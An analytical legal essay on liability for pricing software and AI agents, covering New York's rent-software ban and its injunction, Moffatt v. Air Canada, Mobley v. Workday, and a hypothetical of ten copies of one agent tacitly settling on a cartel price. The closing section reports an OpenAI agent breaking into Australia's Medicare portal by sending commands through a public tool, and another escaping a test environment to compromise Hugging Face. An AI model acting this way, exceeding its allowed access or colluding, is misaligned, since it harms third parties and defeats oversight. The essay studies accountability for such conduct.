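RealPage argues that a recommended price is information and advice, and that advice keeps its constitutional protection when software delivers it. It relies on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug marketers from using records of what doctors prescribed. The Court has also given constitutional protection to video games and described the algorithms that recommend social media posts as a means of expression.

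The company also argues that New York singles out speech by its subject, viewpoint and speaker. It says the law restricts advice about rents but allows software that calculates rent-stabilised limits, and that a landlord can't ask a chatbot to analyse competitors' rents, while a tenant can ask the same chatbot for help in bargaining with the landlord. If a court agrees, it applies strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which states seldom do. RealPage says New York could have enforced its existing antitrust laws or encouraged more housing construction instead.

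James replied that the law regulates conduct. She argued that a landlord's use of the recommended prices creates a hub-and-spoke arrangement, and that the recommendation is part of the anticompetitive conduct (MLex 2026, *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge*). RealPage had also argued that the amendment wasn't really an antitrust provision, which James called a "bewildering proposition" (Vickers 2026, *RealPage argument against rent-setting ban ‘bewildering,’ NY AG says*). She warned that the challenge could undermine antitrust enforcement and loosen the limits on commercial speech (May 2026, *RealPage rent-setting ban challenge could erode antitrust laws, New York AG says*).

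The state is plainly right about ordinary price fixing, because courts don't protect the words competitors use to agree on a price. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949), the Supreme Court upheld an order against union members who picketed an ice company to make it stop selling to nonunion peddlers. The agreement they wanted would have broken Missouri's antitrust law, so their picketing was part of an illegal course of conduct even though their signs were speech.

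New York's landlord rule doesn't require an agreement in the ordinary sense. Prosecutors benefit from not having to prove one, but this also makes the law harder to defend against a free-speech challenge. When two landlords have agreed to follow a program, its recommendation is part of their scheme, but when one landlord buys the program alone, the state has to treat accepting its advice as the illegal conduct.

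### The injunction of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni of the federal court in Manhattan issued a preliminary injunction against the landlord rule. The lawyer Peter Devlin explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that she treated the recommended prices as commercial speech, even though software generates them. The government may regulate commercial speech more freely than political or artistic speech. Under the test lawyers call intermediate scrutiny, it needs a substantial interest, a law that directly advances that interest, and a reasonable fit between the two.

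RealPage had argued that its recommendations weren't commercial speech, because they don't propose a sale between RealPage and the landlord. Caproni did not accept that, but she found that the rule would probably fail even the easier test for commercial speech. She called the decision a "close call", and Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that she found the company only "marginally" likely to prevail. A preliminary injunction holds while the case continues, so she could still uphold the rule in her final judgment.

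The state has asked her to reconsider and vacate the injunction, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage has urged her to keep the injunction in place.

For now, the injunction may protect landlords more clearly than vendors. Devlin describes it as blocking the provision on landlords, and Law360 says it covers part of the law. If the vendor rule remains in force, RealPage can argue that the state must prove an actual agreement among landlords before accusing it of facilitating one. The state can answer that the statute expressly lists licensing such a program as a way of facilitating an agreement.

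RealPage sued only the attorney general, and an injunction ordinarily binds only the parties and those acting with them, so a tenant might still sue a landlord for treble damages under the landlord rule. The landlord would then have to make the free-speech argument itself. Caproni's reasoning would help, but another judge wouldn't have to follow it.

Caproni's reasoning threatens California's law less, because that law punishes an unlawful agreement or coercion rather than the acceptance of advice. San Francisco's ban falls in between because it applies without an agreement, but its limit to nonpublic data gives the city a better argument that the ban fits its purpose.

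New York has had more success with a law that only requires disclosure. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires sellers to disclose when they use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price. The National Retail Federation challenged the law on free-speech grounds, and a federal judge dismissed the suit in October 2025 (Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*). The association appealed, arguing that the judge was wrong to apply the lenient test that courts use for factual disclosures (NRF, 2026). A similar disclosure requirement for leases would be easier to defend than a ban, but it would not give tenants whose rent was set by shared software a new claim against anyone.

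### Hidden agreements and harmless advice

The best argument for a ban like New York's is that programs can raise rents without any agreement that a court could find, as several of the economic models showed. Even when landlords have an agreement, tenants may not be able to plead enough facts to get access to the evidence. The students in Tennessee lost because they didn't establish a relevant market or have enough evidence of harm. New York's landlord rule would not have required either to establish a violation.

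A ban limited to nonpublic data could miss whatever caused the signs of joint pricing among LRO's users, which is some reason to cover public data too.

The argument against New York's ban is that it also covers many landlords who do no harm. RealPage gives the example of someone who owns a single apartment and uses Excel to average the rents on StreetEasy, a listings site. That example is a little weak, because an average may not count as a recommendation. The ChatGPT example is better, because the sponsor conceded that a small landlord who used it this way "is not actually colluding with other landlords". The state could promise not to prosecute such landlords, but they would still depend on the attorney general's restraint, and the promise wouldn't stop private suits.

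A ban could also take away software that sometimes lowers rents. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado vetoed a bill on rent-setting software partly because he didn't want to lose a tool "that could identify vacancies". The rent data from the 2009 slump partly support him, but Calder-Wang and Kim's results for neighbourhoods where many landlords use the software suggest that it may raise rents in other years.

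It is uncertain how much New York's tenants would gain from the ban. RealPage says that its pricing software covers about 2% of the state's rental units, and no more than 21% in any area. Under the White House formula, with an average rent of $1,750, if all the users coordinated, each of their tenants would pay about $6 more a month at a 2% share and $66 more at 21%. That formula probably overstates the harm, but it shows why a statewide average is a poor guide to a neighbourhood where the software is common. RealPage's figures also leave out Yardi and other vendors, whose programs the ban covers too.

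The sponsors had little local evidence to counter this. One of them acknowledged that nobody had been proven guilty of using software to collude on rents in New York, and RealPage says that the attorney general investigated its software in 2022 and 2023 and took no action. This doesn't show that the landlords were innocent, because the difficulty of proving a hidden agreement was a reason for passing the law. But the state had to defend a broad ban with evidence mostly from other places.

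New York could narrow the landlord rule and keep much of its benefit. It could exempt programs that use only public data and the landlord's own records, as San Francisco does. That would protect the small landlord who uses a chatbot, but it would let a large vendor recommend the cartel rent from public listings. New York could instead apply the rule only to programs that price a substantial share of the local market. That would cover the large vendor, but landlords would need to know a program's local market share to tell whether they could legally accept its recommended price, and usually only the vendor has that figure.

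## What the rent cases predict for AI agents shared by many clients

Rent software mostly gives advice, whereas an AI agent can answer a customer, reject a job application, order stock or change a price without anyone's approval. RealPage's programs came close to this when a landlord turned on auto-accept. Companies that license AI agents also tend to choose among a few vendors, as landlords did, so the rent cases offer a rough guide to who will be liable when a shared agent does harm. It is only rough because no jury has yet decided a rent case.

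### Four predictions

If courts treat shared AI agents as they have treated shared rent software, then:

1. Clients will remain exposed to liability even though software chose the act.
2. A right to override the agent will protect a client very little if the client rarely uses it.
3. The vendor will be exposed when it combines its clients' secrets or steers them to a common result.
4. Clients will pay most of the money, while the vendor will have to redesign the product.

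The prediction about money has the weakest basis, because RealPage has paid the tenants nothing so far but could still lose at trial. All four predictions also come from antitrust law, which has some unusual rules. A better test of whether they hold more widely is how courts and legislatures have treated other decisions that companies delegated to software.

### Clients that blame the software

Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the airline's website said that he couldn't. Air Canada refused him the refund, so he took a small claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) recounts the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including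 a chatbot". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, 2024).

The decision supports the prediction that clients stay exposed to liability, but it is a modest precedent. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal never considered whether the airline had tested it properly. Sookman, a Canadian lawyer, suspects that later cases will depend on that question. He also cites a report that the chatbot wasn't built with AI. If so, the case belongs with much older ones about ordinary programs, such as a 1972 American case in which the court held an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued.

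California has put the same idea into a statute that does cover AI. AB 316 applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, which includes clients as well as vendors. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant may still dispute causation, show that the harm was unforeseeable, or offer evidence that someone else was at fault.

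A company can't defend itself by saying that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. This may partly restore the forbidden defence, since the two arguments will often rest on much the same facts. But the foreseeability argument also raises questions about what the company tested and what it knew about earlier incidents. The client and the vendor can also each argue that the other was at fault. Federal antitrust law is much harsher, because one conspirator may have to pay all the damages.

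AB 316 creates no new liability. A plaintiff must first have a claim under another law, and the statute then removes one defence to it. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, similarly bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Clients therefore can't escape liability by saying that the software decided. In the rent cases, though, the harder question has been whether the clients did anything wrong.

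### The vendor as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and they all rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let most of his federal claims proceed. The federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have handed it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

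At the hearing, Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor deliberately builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and that the employers using it don't know. The lawyer acknowledged that no one could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew about the screening. Lin wrote that unless the vendor is liable as an agent, it appears that "no party would be liable". She thought Congress had closed this gap by writing the word "agent" into the statutes.

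Lin also limited when a software company counts as an employer's agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, and neither is the company whose email program delivers the rejections, because their products take no part in deciding whom to hire. The Third Circuit similarly distinguished Cendyn's hotel software from a shared Excel formula, but for a different reason. The antitrust question was what connected the hotels to one another, while Lin asked only what each employer had delegated to Workday.

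The prediction about vendors is therefore too narrow outside antitrust. Workday could be liable without pooling its clients' secrets or steering them to a common result, and in principle even if it had only one client. Mobley also doesn't need to prove that Workday meant to discriminate. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because being aware of a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it. His surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, whatever its purpose. Section 1 requires an agreement and has no equivalent of disparate impact.

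### Recruiters who could have said no

Workday's version of the override defence is that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. Lin thought Mobley's allegations made it plausible that the software decided. Mobley had applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50. This is good evidence that no recruiter read the application, but it doesn't show who chose the reason for rejecting it. The employer might have set a simple requirement that Mobley didn't meet, in which case the software would have done no more than Lin's spreadsheet.

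An unused power to override may even count against the companies that hold it. Under the common law, an agent works subject to the principal's control. This seems to be a problem for Mobley because employers can't see how Workday's software ranks people, but *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) argues that a right of control is enough, however rarely the principal uses it. An employer can override a rejection, switch a feature off, audit the results or cancel the contract. Vendors and clients cite this power to show that the software doesn't decide, but on this argument it helps to establish that the vendor is the client's agent.

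That makes the vendor directly liable under the discrimination statutes, but it doesn't automatically make the client liable for everything the vendor does. Chang acknowledges that some courts require much more control before they treat an agent as an employee and hold the principal liable for its wrongs. A client that often overrides the software is in a better position under either body of law, because it can show that it made its own decisions.

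### Workday in 2026

The case has grown since Lin's first ruling. In May 2025 she conditionally certified a collective action, allowing applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In January 2026 the company argued that the federal age statute doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, according to HR Dive. The court disagreed, and in March Workday sought permission to appeal that point immediately. In June the court kept the California claims in the case because Workday is headquartered in the state (Hoff, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, 2026).

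More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for classes based on race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those who joined. This is its more serious objection, because an applicant whom the software never scored has no complaint against Workday. The landlords similarly argue that a tenant may have paid a rent RealPage never recommended, but a tenant in a cartelised market overpays anyway. Workday adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This objection is weaker, because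 almost every unsuccessful applicant gets one or the other. The useful comparison is whether older applicants failed more often where the features were on, and Workday says that the data from discovery don't include ages.

So far, Mobley's case against Workday contradicts the prediction that clients pay most of the money. Workday is the only defendant, although an employer can't escape the discrimination statutes by delegating its hiring. One likely reason is that Mobley would otherwise have had to sue more than 100 employers, each over a single rejection, while Workday is common to all of them. Another is that landlords collected the higher rents and so had money to give back, while no employer collected the wages Mobley didn't earn. If these explanations are right, clients will pay most of the money when they profit from the agent's wrongdoing, and plaintiffs will otherwise prefer to sue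 the vendor.

### Ten firms with ten copies of one agent

The hardest case for all these rules involves no secrets, no invitation and no contact between competitors. For example, ten competing firms might each license a separate copy of the same commercial AI agent and tell it to maximise profit. The copies share no data and send one another no messages, but each can see competitors' published prices, and prices rise over the following year.

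Suppose demand works as it did on the landlords' street, with the average price of the other nine firms in place of the neighbour's rent. The competitive price is then 33.33 and the cartel price is 50. If all ten copies settle on 50, each firm keeps 50 customers, who together pay about 833 a month more than they would at the competitive price. The overcharge across the whole market is about 8,333 a month.

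The copies could reach that price because they never learn that undercutting is profitable, as the economic models showed. Chica and colleagues call this spurious collusion, a term from earlier work, because no threat of punishment keeps the price high and a firm that undercut the others would profit.

An agent could also arrive at a price of 50 by reasoning about its competitors. It might infer that the other nine firms have given the same instruction to the same model and will therefore pick whatever price it picks. It would then ignore the extra profit from undercutting them, because it would expect them to cut their prices too. It would choose 50 because every firm earns more when all charge 50 than when all charge less.

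The customers would probably lose under Section 1. The Third Circuit wrote that AI lets firms collude "in ways that were inconceivable in 1890", without meeting in secret, but it still required an agreement. The ten firms have neither the pooled data nor the mutual confidence that the hotel guests alleged, and under Judge Bea's reasoning, their separate licences aren't enough.

Treating the copies as people wouldn't turn their predictions into an agreement. The human pricing managers at ten firms, one at each, might all have studied under the same professor, and each might correctly predict what the others will charge. They would have anticipated one another, as the gas stations in Ohlhausen's desert town did, but they wouldn't have agreed on anything. So software's lack of a mind with which to conspire is only part of the problem.

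The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. But in *du Pont v. FTC* (1984), a federal appeals court threw out the Commission's order against makers of gasoline additives whose similar pricing practices had allegedly kept prices up. The companies had adopted the practices independently, and the court required evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. A client that told its AI agent to maximise profit would have a clearly legitimate business reason.

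Agency law gives the customers no claim either, since each firm's price is lawful. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the copies aren't agents in the legal sense. A company that supplies the software, such as Workday, could be. The vendor in the ten-firm case might be an agent of all ten firms, and it would owe its duties to them. The client most likely to complain under agency law would be one whose agent had gone easy on its competitors, but that client has been earning more than it would have under competition.

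Negligence looks more promising because it requires neither agreement nor intent. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's general rule as making people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. A vendor that sold one agent to ten competitors without testing how the copies behave together might well have been careless. But American courts seldom let people recover purely financial losses for negligence unless they had a special relationship with the defendant. After the Aliso Canyon gas leak, California's Supreme Court applied that limit to nearby businesses that had lost customers but suffered no property damage. Moffatt could recover because he relied on false information from Air Canada. A high price is not a false statement, and sellers have no general duty to charge their customers less. The firms therefore wouldn't need to argue that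 the agent acted alone, a defence that AB 316 would bar.

Product liability has a similar limit, because it makes sellers pay for injuries and property damage but not for purely financial losses such as an overcharge. Customers could argue that the agent's design was defective because a safer one was available, for example one that keeps testing lower prices. A court would also have to accept that software is a product, a category traditionally limited to tangible goods. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive expressly covers software, but it too excludes purely financial losses.

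Quite possibly, then, nobody would be liable. The recent statutes don't reliably change that. California's AB 325 requires an agreement or coercion. New York's landlord rule might apply if the ten firms were landlords and the copies read competitors' rents, but it covers only housing, and a court has blocked the state from enforcing it for now.

Small changes to the facts would matter a great deal:

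| Added fact | Who would probably be exposed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's copy proposes a price to another's, which accepts | Both firms | The copies made a deal while doing the job the firms gave them |
| The vendor tells each firm that the agent earns more if competitors use it too, and they sign up knowing that the others have heard this | The firms and the vendor | A court could infer an invitation and its acceptance |
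| The vendor secretly trains every copy not to undercut the others | Possibly only the vendor, possibly nobody | The firms agreed to nothing |
| The firms notice that prices have risen together and keep using the agent | Probably nobody | Knowingly following competitors' prices is lawful |

The first of these outcomes is not certain, because courts have little experience with programs that negotiate. But a company usually can't escape liability by showing that it had forbidden the deal. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld Hilton's antitrust conviction even though its purchasing agent had acted against company policy and his instructions.

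The secretly trained copies raise the same problem in antitrust that the tool in Lin's hypothetical raises in discrimination law. Lin could apply the discrimination statutes to the vendor because they mention agents. Section 1 doesn't prohibit a company from designing a product that makes the firms that license it compete less, unless the company has agreed with someone to restrain trade. Those firms' customers would have to argue that the licences are such agreements, even though the firms didn't know what they were buying.

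### Proposals for holding people to account

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to find a responsible person behind an AI system. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) note that many laws make liability depend on intent, so a company might escape them by using an AI program if the program has no intentions. They propose judging the program by objective standards instead. A court could presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or could ask whether its behaviour met a standard of reasonable care. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the program would be responsible for the result.

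A presumption about foreseeable consequences would help someone like Mobley. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because awareness of an effect isn't intent, but under the presumption, awareness might be enough. The objection is that the presumption would nearly erase the distinction between intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which Congress and the courts treat differently.

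It would do less for the customers of the ten firms. A court could presume that each copy intended a price of 50, but a firm may lawfully intend a high price. The customers would have to prove that the firm agreed with somebody else, and a presumption about one program's intentions wouldn't prove that. A standard of reasonable care would avoid the problem if reasonable care meant charging a competitive price, but courts would then have to decide what that price is, which is the kind of regulation Ohlhausen warned against.

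In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt (2025) draws on the law and economics of human agents, which address the problems of relying on someone who knows more than you do, has discretion and may not be loyal. The usual remedies are to reward good results, monitor the agent and punish breaches. Kolt doubts that these will work well for AI agents that make decisions that are hard to interpret and act very fast and on a large scale. He proposes new technical and legal infrastructure based on the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability.

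Visibility would be useful in the ten-firm case, since a regulator might not currently know that the ten firms use the same agent. Loyalty is less useful, because a loyal agent maximizing its client's profit this month would undercut the other nine firms, but one maximizing profit over the next ten years might keep the price at 50. In either case the customers aren't the agent's principals, and agency law mainly protects principals. Inclusivity might help customers if it means that an agent must take account of people other than its user, but someone would then have to decide how much profit the agent should give up for them.

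Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, offer courts a way to organise evidence. (This is Hannah Chang, not the author of the essay on Workday.) They would have a court examine three features of an AI system:

- how it pursues goals, as a proxy for intent
- how it predicts consequences, as a proxy for foresight
- what safety features it has, as a proxy for the standard of care

The court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved and trace how each contributed to the harm. The AI would owe nothing. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that reproduce protected material on a large scale. The user never asked for any copying, and the developer can say that it made a general-purpose tool. The graph is meant to show which human choices made the copying likely.

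Price fixing is among their case studies, and the method suits the rent litigation fairly well. A graph could run from the RealPage staff who designed the governor, through AIRM, to the head office that turned on auto-accept and the property manager who approved the rent. It would distinguish a landlord that knew about the data pool from one that did not. Lawyers already try to establish much of this from emails and code, but a common format might make dozens of defendants easier to compare.

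The graph would be less help with the ten firms because it would link the vendor to each firm but not the firms to one another, making a hub and spokes without a rim. The copies' pursuit of profit would also look the same whether or not they were competing. Mukherjee and Chang present their method as a way to strengthen existing legal doctrines, so if the doctrine requires an agreement and there isn't one, a court would know how the harm happened but couldn't hold anyone liable for it.

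A legislature could instead give the vendor a narrow duty to test and correct an agent before licensing it to competitors. The vendor would have to run copies against one another in simulated markets and correct any tendency to settle on high prices. Only the vendor could easily do this, because each firm sees only its own copy. But the simulations might not resemble the real market, and a firm could undo the correction with its own instructions. A vendor that had passed the test would also have a good defence if prices rose anyway.

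### An agent that harms a stranger

The rent cases all depend on what competitors did together. But an AI agent working for a single principal can seriously harm someone who is neither a competitor nor a customer. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system (Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026)). It reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The agent had no private account or password. By OpenAI's later account to the government, it got in by sending commands through the portal's public reporting tool, which the server then carried out.

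According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI discovered its agent's breach of the Medicare portal in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation work. The agent had reached four government systems. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, OpenAI notified the agency that runs the portal by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*), and his government set out to investigate whether it was illegal.

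Antitrust law doesn't apply to this, because there was no agreement, no price and no harm to competition. There also seems to have been no outside client, since OpenAI was running the agent for its own purposes. OpenAI was both vendor and principal, so the question of how to divide blame between the two doesn't arise.

Proving intent is still a problem, though a different one from the missing agreement in the ten-firm case. Under the Australian offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, the accused must intend the access and know it is unauthorised. If nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent was doing until August, prosecutors would have to establish the company's fault another way, for instance by showing that its corporate culture tolerated such conduct, which Australian law accepts as a basis for criminal fault. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards fit this case much better than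 the ten-firm case. Breaking into a server is wrongful whether or not anyone else does it, so a court need only ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care to prevent it.

What counts as reasonable care can change within weeks. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, OpenAI reported on 21 July 2026 that an agent had escaped a closed testing environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI might argue that nobody could have foreseen the Medicare breach, which came a month earlier. Both OpenAI and a client that had read the news would find it much harder to argue that about a similar breach today.

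Suppose the agent had been working for 100 paying clients, all research companies, and broke into a different server for each. Each company could say that it had asked only for a lawful report. Without a conspiracy, none of them would be liable for the other 99 break-ins, so no client would face the large potential damages that push landlords to settle. The vendor could face claims over all 100. The prediction that clients pay most of the money would probably be wrong here, as it has been so far in the Workday case.

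The prediction about overrides would hold up better. OpenAI presumably could have stopped its agent at any moment on 18 June, but by its own account it didn't discover the breach for about two months. A client would usually have a harder time noticing, because it sees the finished report and may never look at the steps the agent took to write it.
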